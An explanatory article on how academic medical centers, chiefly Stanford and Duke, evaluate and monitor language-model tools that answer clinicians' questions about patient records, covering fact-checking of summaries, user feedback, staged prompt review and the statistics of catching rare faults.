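Clinicians at Stanford Health Care, Stanford University's hospital system, can use a tool called ChatEHR to ask a language model about a patient's electronic health record (EHR). They can type any request, including ones the tool's builders never planned for. Shah, Ambers and colleagues (2026), in *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center*, describe how they built the tool and monitored its first three months of general use.

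An earlier Stanford tool, SecureGPT, was a separate web application, so staff had to copy text from the health record and paste it in. ChatEHR works inside the record system and automatically loads the record, which can be as long as 20 million tokens (words or parts of words). When a record is too long for the model, the software splits it into parts, sends them to the model in parallel and combines the responses.

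### Fixed tasks and open questions

ChatEHR has two modes, automations and an open chat. Automations apply the same instructions to many patients' records. One automation looks for patients who may be suited to hospice care in the hospital, and another looks for infections after surgery. Stanford has seven automations in routine use. In the open chat, a clinician selects all or part of one patient's record and types a question about it.

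Because an automation's task is fixed, staff can decide what counts as a correct answer before release. They build a reference set from patient records, the prompt, and answers that clinicians agreed on. They test the automation against this set again whenever a developer updates or withdraws the underlying model. They also periodically re-extract some of the records and compare them with the originals, which can reveal that a change in the record system has broken the automation's access to data.

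In a 2024 pilot at an ear, nose and throat clinic, two-thirds of the summaries for upcoming visits were usable. In another pilot that year, only one in eight drafts of nurses' shift summaries was usable. Kellogg and colleagues would monitor both tasks as a single capability, summarization. The pilots used different data and judges, but a gap this wide is a reason to also check each task separately.

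Staff can't prepare the right answers for the open chat because they don't know what clinicians will ask. One may ask about recent chemotherapy, and another may ask what is delaying a patient's discharge.

### How corrections enter the reference set

Clinicians who receive an automation's results can record whether they agree, and staff add these judgments to its reference set, which can help test later models. Clinicians agreed with 81 percent of the hospice suggestions and 77.9 percent of those for surgical co-management, in which a hospital physician helps care for a surgical patient. For infections, the target is only 10 percent agreement, because the automation is meant to miss as few infections as possible, even if that means many false alarms.

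If clinicians judge only flagged patients, their corrections won't include suitable patients the automation missed. Suppose the automation screens 600 charts and flags 30, 24 of them correctly, but misses six suitable patients among the other 570. It has found only 80 percent of the suitable patients, but the clinicians' labels include none of those six. Staff would also have to read some unflagged charts to find them, and a random sample of 100 would contain only about one.

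Stanford has no agreement rate for the automation that selects patients for transfer to a unit for less severe cases, because it introduced the automation before it began collecting feedback consistently.

### What MedHELM could show in advance

Stanford chose models for ChatEHR using early results from MedHELM, a collection of medical benchmarks that Stanford researchers helped develop. *Holistic evaluation of large language models for medical tasks with MedHELM* (Bedi et al., 2026) lists 121 medical tasks in 22 groups, which 29 clinicians helped to refine. MedHELM's 37 benchmarks cover every group. The paper compares nine models from 2024 or early 2025. They averaged between 0.74 and 0.85 out of 1 on writing clinical notes, but only 0.53 to 0.63 on administrative work. Results like these can help a hospital avoid a model that is weak at a planned task.

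Thirteen of the benchmarks require free-text answers, which a panel of three judge models grades. On 56 answers from two of these benchmarks, the panel agreed with clinicians about as well as clinicians agreed with one another (0.47 versus 0.43, where 1 is perfect). Nobody had checked the panel on the other 11.

MedHELM's designers could not anticipate what people would ask once they had the chat. Fifteen of the 22 groups have only one benchmark, and a good score for summarizing a conversation between doctor and patient is weak evidence that a model can answer a pathologist's question about a record spanning many years. Shah and colleagues concluded that no set of benchmarks can cover every later use of such a system, so they turned to the logs of real conversations.

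### From 15 users to 7,000 eligible clinicians

Fifteen people began testing the chat in January 2025, and more than 150 had joined by the end of the pilot in June. Staff gathered comments through two surveys, 15 interviews and a shared message channel. To choose the system prompt, they ran three versions on five questions about each of ten patients, and a physician graded all 150 answers. The version they chose tells the model to rely only on the patient's record.

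Based on SecureGPT's logs and user surveys, the team expected summaries to be a common request, so it tested summaries from the July conversations before asking hospital leaders to approve a wider release. On September 9, 2025, Stanford opened the chat to all of its roughly 7,000 physicians and advanced practice providers (such as nurse practitioners).

New users first had to complete training. A video explained how to write prompts and stressed that users should verify answers before relying on them. Of 114 people who answered a survey about it, 99 said it had prepared them. By early December, 1,075 people had completed the training, and about 100 used the chat each day. Shah Lab's *ChatEHR* reports more than 3,400 active users by July 2026. The slow start gave the team several months to study real use at fairly low volume.

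### Sorting the logs into tasks

Software logged every conversation, and a language model, GPT-4.1, rewrote each request as a short task description. A request to look for heart problems, for example, became "Review cardiology history". A clustering program then grouped similar descriptions. Separately, GPT-4.1 sorted the requests by type of language work, such as summarization, question answering or translation.

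This produced 849 groups of medical tasks. Summaries made up 30.3 percent of requests, as the team had expected. Record review, such as looking for recent chemotherapy, made up another 27.6 percent. Only 10 of the 20 most common tasks matched one on MedHELM's list.

Neither figure directly counts unforeseen uses. The program started with 1,000 groups and merged those that were close together, so a different setting would have given a different total. The matching rule was also so strict that "Summarize patient clinical history" counted as a new task even though the list includes "Create synopses of clinical documents". The sorting is more useful for showing staff which requests are common enough to deserve their own test.

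Clinicians checked the sorting of 100 random requests. Two of them agreed with an average of 73.5 percent of the medical labels, and two others with 69.5 percent of the language labels. Labels this rough are good enough for finding common tasks but less suitable for comparing error rates between tasks, since more than a quarter of the requests may be in the wrong group.

Some common requests can later become automations, with fixed instructions and a reference set. According to Stanford HAI's *How To Build a Safe, Secure Medical AI Platform* (2025), clinicians who used the chat were already proposing new automations. The open chat can therefore supply examples for building a metric where none exists.

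### Checking summaries against the record

To estimate errors in the summaries, Stanford adapted a method that checks a text one claim at a time. Min and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, break a text into atomic facts, which are short statements that each contain one piece of information. A language model or a person then checks whether a chosen source supports each one. The score is:

FActScore = supported facts / all facts in the text

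Suppose a summary contains 20 facts and the only mistake is a tenfold overdose of warfarin. Its score is 19/20, or 0.95, the same as if the only mistake were a wrong appointment time. *OpenFActScore* (2025) explains that the method assumes every fact is equally important. Leaving out warfarin would raise the score to 19/19, or 1.0, because the formula doesn't count omissions. Unlike a word-overlap score, though, the method identifies the unsupported statement, so a person can judge how serious it is.

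Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (2025), in *VeriFact*, apply the idea to clinical text, with the patient's own record as the source. Stanford's adapted version works in four steps:

1. Software cuts the summary and the record into passages of 500 characters, each overlapping the next by 50.
2. For each passage of the summary, it retrieves up to 200 passages of the record with the most similar meaning.
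3. A judge model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, decides whether the retrieved text supports every clinically relevant fact in the passage, and explains its verdict in one or two sentences.
4. A second prompt sorts the unsupported facts in those explanations into hallucinations and inaccuracies.

A hallucination is a statement with no support in the retrieved text, such as a procedure the record doesn't mention. An inaccuracy contradicts the record, for example by giving a lab value as 5.0 when the record has 3.5.

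Stanford ran the checker on all summaries from July, and on those in a 10 percent sample of conversations from September 9 to December 1.

| | Pilot, July 2025 | General use, September to December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations examined | 1,137 | 1,649 |
| Answers in them | 1,796 | 2,387 |
| Summaries checked | 447 | 719 |
| Hallucinations per summary | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Inaccuracies per summary | 1.75 | 1.60 |
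| Summaries with at most one unsupported claim | 44% | 50% |

The estimates barely changed as access widened. Shah and colleagues give no margins of error, so the small drop in inaccuracies may be due to chance. The number of errors also varied widely between summaries, which the averages don't show. If half the summaries had at most one unsupported claim, the other half must have averaged at least 3.7 for the overall average to reach 2.33.

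The checker missed many answers that were effectively summaries, because it ran only on requests whose language label was summarization. "Summarize this patient's medical history" qualified, but "What is this patient's medical history?" was labeled question answering, although the answers could be nearly identical. The checker skipped 70 percent of the sampled answers. One worked example in the labeling instructions also mistakenly gives a request for a discharge summary the number for text classification, which may have led the model to mislabel similar requests.

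### How far to trust the error count

Shah and colleagues report no comparison between the adapted checker's verdicts and clinicians' own. Staff did read some of the errors from the pilot by hand, but the paper doesn't say how many of the checker's warnings were right or how many errors it missed. Without those two rates, an average of 2.33 unsupported claims is compatible with very different amounts of real error. Suppose each summary contains 30 facts:

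| Real errors the checker catches | Correct facts it wrongly flags | Real errors per summary | Claims the checker would report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0% | 2.9 | 2.3 |
| 80% | 5% | 1.1 | 2.3 |

Several features of the method could cause false alarms. Cutting text every 500 characters can separate a drug from its dose. The 200 retrieved passages contain at most 100,000 characters, or roughly 25,000 tokens, while about two-thirds of chat requests involved more than 120,000 tokens. If the software does not retrieve the passage containing the supporting sentence, the checker may count a correct statement as a hallucination. It also flags correct conclusions that require medical knowledge beyond the record.

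The count could also be lower because the judge model gives only one short explanation per passage. If a passage has three unsupported facts, the explanation may mention only one or two.

Clinicians could measure both kinds of mistake by judging a random sample of flagged and unflagged passages without seeing which ones the checker had flagged. Until someone does this, the figures are more useful for comparing months than for estimating how many errors a doctor should expect, and even comparing months assumes that the checker's error rates stay the same.

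The team had also planned to identify factors associated with errors, but the published results only describe the types of error found by manual review in the pilot. The model often confused the order of events, mixed up numbers such as lab values, or attributed actions to the wrong person. It also misread the overall plan of care, for example by taking tests for a lung problem as tests for a heart problem. The paper doesn't give counts of each type or compare error rates for long and short records, or for different kinds of data, although the logs record both.

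### Feedback from a small minority

Users can give any answer a thumbs-up or thumbs-down and describe what went wrong. Only about 5 percent of the 1,075 trained users, or about 54 people, did so. Their ratings covered hundreds of kinds of task, and two-thirds were positive.

Approval ranged from 72.6 percent for summaries of a patient's history to 95.6 percent for questions about barriers to discharge. Shah and colleagues don't report the number of ratings behind each rate. The 91.7 percent rate for team assessment notes, for example, could mean 11 positive ratings out of 12.

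Feedback can also become scarce after a pilot. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel, 2025) describes a similar chat tool at a Belgian university hospital, first in a one-month trial with volunteers and then in five months of routine use.

| | Pilot | Routine use |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 28 senior physicians | 1,028 physicians, nurses and students |
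| Conversations | 482 | 14,910 |
| Ratings | 47 | 190 |
| Share of answers rated | 5.8% | Under 1% |
| Positive ratings | 25 | 90 |
| Conversations outside the four main uses | 1% | 5% |

The researchers suggest that the volunteers were unusually keen and knew that others were watching. Clinicians on a busy ward also have little reason to rate an answer that is good enough. The hospital was getting less feedback per answer while people were trying more kinds of request, with a growing share of conversations outside the four main uses. The Stanford figure counts users rather than answers, so the two hospitals' rates aren't directly comparable.

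The ratings could mislead. One Belgian physician gave an answer a thumbs-up but commented that it had failed to transcribe the measurements from an eye operation. Another reported a hallucination because the notes didn't mention that doctors were considering palliative care, but added that the claim was true. The most common reason physicians gave for a negative rating was an omission, which Stanford's checker doesn't count.

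Griot and colleagues conclude that hospitals can't rely only on ratings that users volunteer, and suggest also reading a random sample of conversations and using other models to detect unsafe answers. At their hospital, a small group of physicians called "EHR champions" have agreed to try each new model in real clinical work before everyone else receives it.

### Staff time and harm to patients

Clinicians did little reading to monitor Stanford's chat, at least in the steps that the paper describes. Four clinicians each judged 100 task labels, and software did nearly all the checking of summaries. Shah and colleagues assume that a typical chart search takes ten minutes. At that rate, clinicians would need about 120 hours to check the 719 summaries against the records. A random sample of 100 would take about 17 hours and would let clinicians look for omissions, which the software did not check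 for.

The largest share of the review falls to users, who are trained to verify every answer they use. Nobody has measured how long this takes. Assuming that each of 300 daily requests saves ten minutes, the researchers estimate that the chat saves 50 hours a day, worth about $2.2 million a year. If verifying an answer takes three minutes, and the ten-minute figure doesn't already include that time, the saving falls to 35 hours a day, or about $1.5 million a year. Users who skip the check save more time but may pass on errors.

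Automations more clearly reduce reading, because people review only the cases the software selects. Shah Lab reports that the hospice automation screens 600 charts to find between 10 and 40 eligible patients, avoiding 18 to 20 hours of chart review each day. But the automations need reference sets and continuing maintenance, and the published savings don't show how many staff hours went into monitoring. *Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care* (Keyes, Callahan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out Stanford's general monitoring plan, acknowledges that the effort and cost of monitoring may be a problem for hospitals with fewer resources. The plan requires each system to have a named person who acts when a metric changes.

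Neither hospital measured harm to patients. Stanford's checker has the judge model rate the worst harm that a summary's errors could cause, on a scale from none to death, but the paper reports no results from this step. The unsupported claims, 2.33 on average, could therefore be mostly wrong dates, or they could include dangerous doses. The paper describes a benefit to one patient. Pathologists had been unable to identify a tumor after almost 70 stains, but ChatEHR found an earlier diagnosis from another institution that led them to a definite answer. The paper does not count the cases in which a wrong or incomplete answer affected care.

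Shah and colleagues also worry that users will check ChatEHR's answers less as they get used to the tool. They plan to link each fact in an answer to its exact place in the record, and recommend monitoring how often users open the source documents. This could help the hospital notice a drop in checking before an error reaches a patient, although users may open a document without reading it carefully.

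## Scout at Duke, where review grows with the number of users

Duke Health, a hospital system in North Carolina, has a record assistant called Scout that is much like Stanford's ChatEHR. Clinicians give Scout a prompt about one patient, such as "summarize this admission". It searches the patient's notes, test results and medications, then writes an answer. Clinicians can also save a prompt for themselves or colleagues to reuse. Duke requires little formal review of a prompt that only its author uses, and more as other people start using it. Yeh, Gao and colleagues (2026) call this "review proportional to reach" in *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search*.

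Scout attaches citations to the claims in its answers. Clicking a citation opens the note or test result behind the claim, so a user can check it without searching the record again. Scout doesn't diagnose or recommend treatment, and it keeps no memory of earlier tasks.

### A trial with 200 patient cases

*A Randomized Controlled Trial and Pilot of Scout*, by Gao, Balu and colleagues, describes Duke's first test of Scout, a randomized trial that ran from September to December 2025. Senior physicians in seven specialties each wrote a realistic task, such as preparing a patient's file for a kidney transplant meeting, and chose ten patients for it. Twenty clinicians and other staff who did similar work then completed a task for ten patients each, five with Scout and five with only the record system. Whether they started with Scout was random. This crossover design compares each person's work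 with Scout to the same person's work without it, so differences in speed between people matter less.

Participants timed themselves, and their times included waiting for Scout and checking its answers. The geometric mean was 9.67 minutes with the record system alone and 6.03 minutes with Scout, a reduction of 37.6 percent.

The physician who had written each task graded the results from 0 to 10, without knowing who had done the work or whether they had used Scout. The researchers had decided in advance that Scout would count as "non-inferior" if they could rule out a drop of half a point or more. It met this standard on all three measures:

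| Measure | Record system alone | With Scout | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 8.08 | 8.28 | +0.20 (−0.20 to 0.61) |
| Completeness | 7.39 | 8.23 | +0.84 (0.44 to 1.24) |
| Relevance | 8.50 | 8.55 | +0.05 (−0.33 to 0.43) |

These grades are for work a person had already checked, so they don't measure the accuracy of Scout's unchecked answers. Participants rated their own performance slightly lower with Scout, perhaps because they were less sure how to verify its output.

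The researchers separately reviewed Scout's own answers for five patients, manually checking all 187 claims. None were fabricated, but six (3.2 percent) were unsupported. Some of the six relied on findings that newer notes contradicted, and two were true but lacked the right citation. A judge model had flagged 17 claims, 11 of them wrongly. Duke therefore uses judge models only as a first pass and has people confirm a problem before reporting it.

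The Duke Institute for Health Innovation built and runs Scout. Its *Impact Report Volume 26* (2026) describes a "near-zero rate of unsupported or fabricated responses" in early internal testing. That is hard to reconcile with six unsupported claims in answers about five patients, unless the internal tests used easier questions or a looser standard.

### From 213 early users to 8,306 eligible accounts

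A limited launch began during the trial. By the end of 2025, 213 staff who had worked with the institute before had given Scout 6,641 tasks. Over the next four months, Duke's security office tried to make Scout leak information from one patient's record into another's. The office did not succeed, but it found other weaknesses, which the institute fixed. Meanwhile, access expanded to more specialties and later spread by word of mouth.

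On July 9, 2026, Duke opened Scout to 8,306 accounts, mostly belonging to physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Users first had to complete a course that took about 11 minutes. The average number of first-time users rose from 2.9 a day before the opening to 61 a day in the four weeks after it.

Scout had received 80,465 tasks from 2,635 people by August 6. The Duke Institute for Health Innovation had counted just over 35,000 tasks by May, so the total more than doubled in about three months. If an independent reviewer spent three minutes on each answer, checking all of them would take about 4,000 hours, or two years of full-time work.

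### Four steps for a reusable prompt

A saved prompt is called a SmartTask. The user types a period and a short name, and Scout runs the full instruction on the current patient's record. Yeh and colleagues describe four steps, each with its own review requirements:

| Step | Users | Required review | Oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | 1 | The user checks every output | The user |
| Trial | About 1 to 5 | Over 85% success on accuracy, completeness and relevance, across at least 5 patient cases | Local team |
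| Limited launch | About 6 to 20 | At least 30 evaluated runs, covering safety as well; teaching material for users | Local team, with central review |
| Duke Approved | Everyone eligible for that use | Continuing automated fact-checks, comparisons between cases and judge-model audits | Health system's governance group |

If a team reviews exactly five cases and each one either passes or fails, the 85 percent rule allows no failures, since four out of five is 80 percent. With seven cases, one could fail.

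Users had run 752 SmartTasks a total of 15,322 times by August 6. Only two had completed approval for the whole health system.

The ladder concentrates staff time on the prompts whose faults could affect the most outputs. Suppose a prompt leaves out an allergy in 2 percent of its outputs. A doctor who runs it 50 times will get about one faulty output, but if staff across the hospital run it 5,000 times, they will get about 100. Reviewing 30 outputs takes about an hour and a half in either case, so the same work can prevent far more errors when the prompt is widely used.

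Giving every prompt the same review would be wasteful. People had run each of the 752 prompts only about 20 times on average, so evaluating 30 runs of each would require 22,560 runs, more than people had made. At three minutes per run, the review would take 1,128 hours, compared with three hours for the two approved prompts.

Yeh and colleagues argue against limiting who may write prompts, because restrictions led staff to keep prompts in personal documents, where nobody could monitor them. Duke instead keeps authorship open, and Scout logs each run of a SmartTask with its answer, citations and any feedback. Staff can sample these runs, retest a prompt after a model update, and find the people who used it if a fault turns up.

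### The 750 prompts without full approval

The other 750 prompts remained with individuals or small groups. At the first step, the only required check on a prompt's output is the user's own reading, which may become less careful after the first dozen good answers. Yeh and colleagues do not report how many of the 750 had passed the five-case review, or how many of the 15,322 runs came from the two approved prompts.

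The institute can't count on users to report problems either. They rated only 4.2 percent of Scout's answers during the early launch. At the Belgian hospital in *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records*, feedback fell after the pilot ended. So staff would also need to read a small random sample of runs from across the 750.

The number of users is also an imperfect measure of a prompt's potential harm. The most active fifth of Scout's users accounted for 59 percent of all tasks. One doctor who runs a personal prompt on every patient may affect more people than ten colleagues who each try a prompt once. A prompt that lists medication doses deserves more review than one that lists past appointments. A hospital copying the ladder could base the amount of review on the number of runs and the worst likely error, as well as the number of users.

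Most tasks fall outside the ladder, since SmartTasks accounted for only 19 percent of them. Another 26.5 percent used a prompt that appeared word for word in at least two patients' records but that nobody had saved as a SmartTask. These 21,346 tasks can repeat a fault just as easily as SmartTasks can. Since Scout logs the text of each prompt, the institute could search for the most repeated ones and encourage the people who wrote them to save them as SmartTasks.

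### Medication doses that only clinicians noticed

In April 2026, clinicians evaluating a prompt for hospital discharge summaries noticed that the model sometimes misread doses that doctors had described in sentences, then added them up incorrectly. Suppose a note says that a patient takes "10 mg daily, as two 5 mg tablets". A model that adds the two tablets to the 10 mg might report 20 mg. "20 mg daily" would look normal in a summary, and Yeh and colleagues report that only reviewers who knew the conventions of clinical notes could spot this kind of error.

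The institute changed the prompt so that Scout had to copy medication information word for word and could not calculate doses. It added the rule to the version under evaluation, then to the saved SmartTask, and finally to Scout's system prompt, which applies to every task. The correction was in place by June. The clinicians had found the defect before the prompt entered clinical use, so no affected summary reached a patient's chart.

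The last step matters most for the 750 other prompts, because the rule that came from closely reviewing one prompt now covers all of them, as well as questions that people type only once. Concentrated review can therefore protect prompts that nobody has reviewed, provided the fault comes from the underlying system and staff fix it there.

However, an instruction is a weaker safeguard than an automated test because a language model may not always follow it. Yeh and colleagues report no count of dose errors before or after the change. The institute can keep checking for the fault with a reference set, described by Gao and colleagues, that staff can rerun whenever a prompt or model changes. If staff added the discharge summaries that revealed the fault, rerunning the set would show whether it had returned.

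The defect also shows a weakness in the 85 percent rule. With a larger set of cases, a prompt could pass even if one output in ten contained a dangerous dose. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (Lonkar, 2026) proposes separate limits for errors in critical items, such as amounts and account numbers, so that a good overall score can't hide them. A hospital could set similar limits for errors in doses and allergies.

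### An answer that could have lacked evidence

The second defect was in Scout's software. To answer a question, Scout uses subagents, parts of the system that each search one kind of data. In May 2026, testing showed that a subagent could, in rare cases, begin to return evidence and then fail. Scout checked for evidence only once, after the subagent's turn, so it could write an answer with no evidence to support it.

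The institute moved the check so that it runs just before Scout writes its final answer, whether or not an earlier step has failed. It also added two regression tests, which are automated tests built from a past failure. They run before every release and confirm that Scout can't answer without evidence.

This fault was easier to turn into a test than the dose error. A program can check whether an answer has any supporting evidence, but recognizing a misread dose requires knowing how doctors write. Developers can also make a subagent fail on purpose instead of waiting for a rare failure to happen again.

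The incident also led the institute to build a reporting form into Scout that alerts the technical team to each submission. Users had previously sent many reports by email or through a chat channel, which became too slow as use grew.

Both defects were found before Scout opened to 8,306 accounts, which is a good argument for releasing it in stages. But several hundred people were using it by then, and Yeh and colleagues do not report whether any of them received an answer without evidence. They also acknowledge lacking a complete record of incidents, so these two cases don't show how many defects the reviews missed.

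### The chance of seeing a fault

How much can five or thirty reviews reveal? Suppose a prompt produces a faulty output with probability p. The probability that one output has no fault is 1 − p. If the outputs are independent, the probability that all n reviewed outputs are free of faults is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. The chance of seeing at least one fault is therefore:

P(at least one fault) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

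| True fault rate | 5 reviews | 30 reviews | 187 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 67% | 99.9% | Almost 100% |
| 5% | 23% | 79% | Over 99.9% |
| 1% | 5% | 26% | 85% |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 3% | 17% |

Reviewing five cases will usually expose a prompt that fails a fifth of the time. It has a more than 75% chance of missing a fault that affects one output in twenty. Even 30 reviews will probably miss a fault that affects one output in a hundred.

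The same formula shows how bad a prompt could still be after a clean review. The usual method is to find the fault rate at which a clean result would occur only 5 percent of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

p_upper = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Any higher fault rate would make a clean result even less likely. This limit is called the 95 percent upper bound.

| Reviews without a fault | 95% upper bound on the fault rate |
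|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 187 | 1.6% |
| 299 | 1% |

A prompt that handles five cases without an error could still fail almost half the time. That may be tolerable for a few users who check every output, but it would be alarming for a whole hospital.

For more than 30 reviews, dividing 3 by the number of reviews is a good shortcut. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* to surgeons who might conclude from a series of operations without complications that the risk was zero.

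Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the same reasoning to safety tests of language models. To judge how far a clean result should change someone's mind, Kaur compares how likely it is under two possible fault rates. If one prompt fails 10 percent of the time and another fails 5 percent, five clean reviews are only 1.3 times as likely with the better prompt, so they barely help to tell the two apart. Thirty clean reviews are about five times as likely. But if the rates are 0.1 and 0.05 percent, even 520 clean reviews are only 1.3 times as likely with the better prompt.

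Looking for rare faults by reading more outputs therefore takes a lot of work. Kaur recommends tests that separate good systems from bad ones more sharply. For the discharge summaries, clinicians could choose patients whose notes describe doses in complicated ways. If the fault appears in 1 percent of all summaries but 20 percent of the summaries for those patients, reviewing five of theirs gives a 67 percent chance of finding it, compared with 5 percent for five chosen at random. The hospital would still need a random sample to estimate how often the fault occurs in ordinary use.

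The bound applies only to the kind of fault that reviewers looked for and did not find. In Scout's trial, the 1.6 percent figure applies to fabricated claims. Reviewers found six unsupported claims among the 187, so the upper bound for those is about 6 percent. The bound also assumes that reviewers catch every fault. If they catch only half, the bound after 30 clean reviews doubles to about 19 percent.

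### Why 187 claims are worth less than 187 reviews

The 187 claims came from answers about only five patients, an average of 37 each. Claims in one answer depend on the same record, prompt and search, so they tend to be right or wrong together. If a search misses the latest hospital stay, for example, many claims may be out of date. Once an answer has proved reliable, another correct claim from it adds less information than a claim about a new patient. Lonkar similarly warns that, in financial records, pages from one document or invoices from one supplier may not be independent.

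A standard correction for this replaces n with a smaller effective number:

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here, m is the number of claims per answer, and ρ measures how strongly claims in the same answer tend to share a fault, from 0 (no connection) to 1 (all right or all wrong). Gao and colleagues do not report ρ, but a few possible values show how much it matters:

| ρ | Effective number of claims | 95% upper bound on fabricated claims |
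|---|---|---|
| 0 | 187 | 1.6% |
| 0.05 | 66 | 4.4% |
| 0.2 | 23 | 12% |
| 1 | 5 | 45% |

The correction is only approximate for rare faults, but even a weak connection between claims nearly triples the bound. If fabrication affected whole answers at a time, the review would be no more informative than five clean cases.

The same problem can affect the third step of the ladder, which, as published, requires 30 runs but not 30 different patients. A team could meet that requirement by running a prompt five times on each of six patients, but it would learn less than the 9.5 percent bound suggests. Requiring different patients, ideally from several wards, would make the 30 reviews more informative with little extra work.

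### Thresholds that nobody has validated

Yeh and colleagues call the ladder's thresholds pragmatic and say that nobody has independently validated them. They did not test whether any of the requirements reduced errors or improved patients' outcomes. The lack of evidence matters beyond Duke because the institute is licensing Scout to other health systems, whose records and staff may differ.

A team can use the formula to calculate how many reviews a stricter threshold would require, but not to decide how much risk is acceptable. Bringing the bound down to 1 percent would take 299 independent reviews without a fault, or about 15 hours at three minutes each. That would be excessive for a doctor's personal prompt but reasonable for one that thousands of clinicians may use. A major model update would weaken the result, since the reviews covered the old model's outputs.

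Duke already has the logs to test its thresholds. Reviewers could read several hundred later outputs from prompts that passed at five cases and several hundred from prompts that passed at 30 runs, without knowing which review each prompt had passed. If serious faults were common in these outputs, the thresholds would be too low. If the two groups had similar fault rates, the additional runs might not be worth the time.

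## Automated screening that decides what people read

In the hospital monitoring that Kellogg and colleagues propose, an automated signal selects which outputs people read. Such screening can save reviewers a lot of time, but nobody reads the outputs it leaves out.

### Disagreement between two agents

*EviSearch* (Ahuja, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) uses disagreement between AI agents to choose what people review. The system reads published trials of prostate cancer treatments and fills in a table with 133 columns, including trial design, survival and side effects. One agent receives the whole publication, including images of its pages, while another sees only the text of the pages it finds by searching. Because they read the document differently, they tend to make different mistakes.

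A third agent extracts the values independently, then compares all three versions and chooses one. A verifier also reads the cited page and works out its own answer. If the first two agents disagree, or the verifier can't reproduce the value, the system queues that table cell for human review.

The queue contained 15.6 percent of the cells and about 40 percent of the errors. Roughly 27 percent of the queued cells were wrong. In a table of 1,000 cells, reviewers would read 156 and find about 42 errors, leaving about 63 in the other 844.

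| Cells reviewed | Share of all cells | Accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 91.70% |
| Random selection | 15.6% | 93.00% |
| The queue | 15.6% | 95.22% |
| The queue, then cells that both agents left empty | 63.4% | 98.04% |

Reviewing cells beyond the queue improves accuracy much less per cell. Reviewing the queue adds 3.52 points of accuracy, or 0.23 points for each 1 percent of the cells. The next batch is three times as large but adds only 2.82 points, or 0.06 for each 1 percent. Choosing cells at random from outside the queue would do almost as well, because once reviewers have read the cells where the agents disagree, the system provides little information about where the remaining errors are. Most of those errors are in cells where the two agents agreed.

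The real benefit is probably smaller. The calculation assumes that reviewers correct every error they see, and people miss some. A judge model, Claude Opus 5, graded the answers against clinicians' reference values, 0.8 percent of which contradicted their source. The searching agent alone was also slightly more accurate than the full system. Reviewing random entries in that agent's table would bring accuracy to 93.47 percent, so the queue's advantage over the best simple alternative is 1.75 percentage points.

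The researchers also tried letting the verifier exclude values without human review, but 53 percent of the values it removed were correct. It had often removed these because it failed to find something that was on the page. Its flags are therefore better used to select values for human review than to delete values automatically.

### What the flagged cases can't reveal about the rest

*English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (Philippov, Salman et al., 2026) used screening to correct a benchmark of 4,917 items. Each item requires choosing the dictionary meaning a word has in a particular sentence. Eight variants of GPT-5.5 answered every item, and on 363 items at least six gave answers that differed from the existing label. Three professional lexicographers then reviewed those 363 items without seeing the existing label or one another's choices.

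A label needed the support of two lexicographers. They changed 211 labels, confirmed 96, and removed 56 items that they could not answer or agree on. In one corrected item, the old label was based on reading "the past week" as seven days starting on a Sunday. Nearly three-quarters of the flagged items had a problem, so the screening saved the lexicographers a lot of unproductive reading.

The 211 corrections amount to 4.3 percent of the benchmark, but Philippov and colleagues do not treat this as its error rate, because nobody reviewed 4,554 of the items. They also describe a bias in the corrections. Reviewers could change a label only where the models had disagreed with it, so the changes tend to favor readings that language models are likely to give. Language models may therefore score better on the corrected benchmark than they would if lexicographers had checked a random selection of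 items.

Gemini and Claude, which had no part in the flagging, agreed with the lexicographers about as well as GPT-5.5 did, so the corrections are less likely to favor GPT-5.5 alone. But different models can share mistakes. When the researchers merged closely related meanings, agreement was 0.93 between models and 0.81 between lexicographers, where 1 is perfect. Three leading models chose the same meaning of "negotiation" in one sentence, and all three lexicographers rejected it.

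To estimate how many errors remained, the researchers asked five other models about the unreviewed items. All five disagreed with the label on 16 items, and at least four did on 51. These counts again miss any error that the models share with the old labels. A random sample would be more informative. If lexicographers checked 150 randomly chosen unflagged items and found no errors, the 95 percent upper bound on the error rate would be about 2 percent, or 91 wrong labels among the 4,554. Philippov and colleagues plan to collect such a sample.

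### Predicting which answers users will reject

Screening can also happen before the language model answers. Unell, Fuentes and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Centered Evaluation*, studied a chat tool built into the patient records of an academic medical center. They trained a simple statistical model to predict whether a user would give the answer a thumbs-down. Its inputs were the text of the question, the user's job and department, and which language model would answer.

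Users had rated only 1.6 percent of 74,729 interactions. After removing follow-up questions and incomplete records, the researchers had 878 rated questions. They tested the predictions on later weeks of use, adding each week's ratings to the training data before predicting the next.

Given one rejected and one accepted answer, the predictor assigned the higher risk to the rejected one 71.9 percent of the time. Guessing would achieve 50 percent, and GPT-4.1 did little better than that when asked to make the same prediction. The test period had 168 rejected and 259 accepted answers. The hospital can choose how high the predicted risk must be before it flags a question:

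| Risk threshold | Questions flagged | Rejections caught | Rejections missed | Accepted answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.833 | 25 | 22 | 146 | 3 |
| 0.565 | 135 | 80 | 88 | 55 |
| 0.365 | 263 | 138 | 30 | 125 |
| 0.206 | 346 | 158 | 10 | 188 |
| 0.102 | 415 | 167 | 1 | 248 |

The strictest threshold gives reviewers a short list that is nearly all rejections, but it misses 87 percent of all rejections. To catch 94 percent, the hospital would have to flag 81 percent of the questions, which would save little reading. The thresholds in the middle rows might be useful for an inexpensive automated check but would still be demanding for human reviewers.

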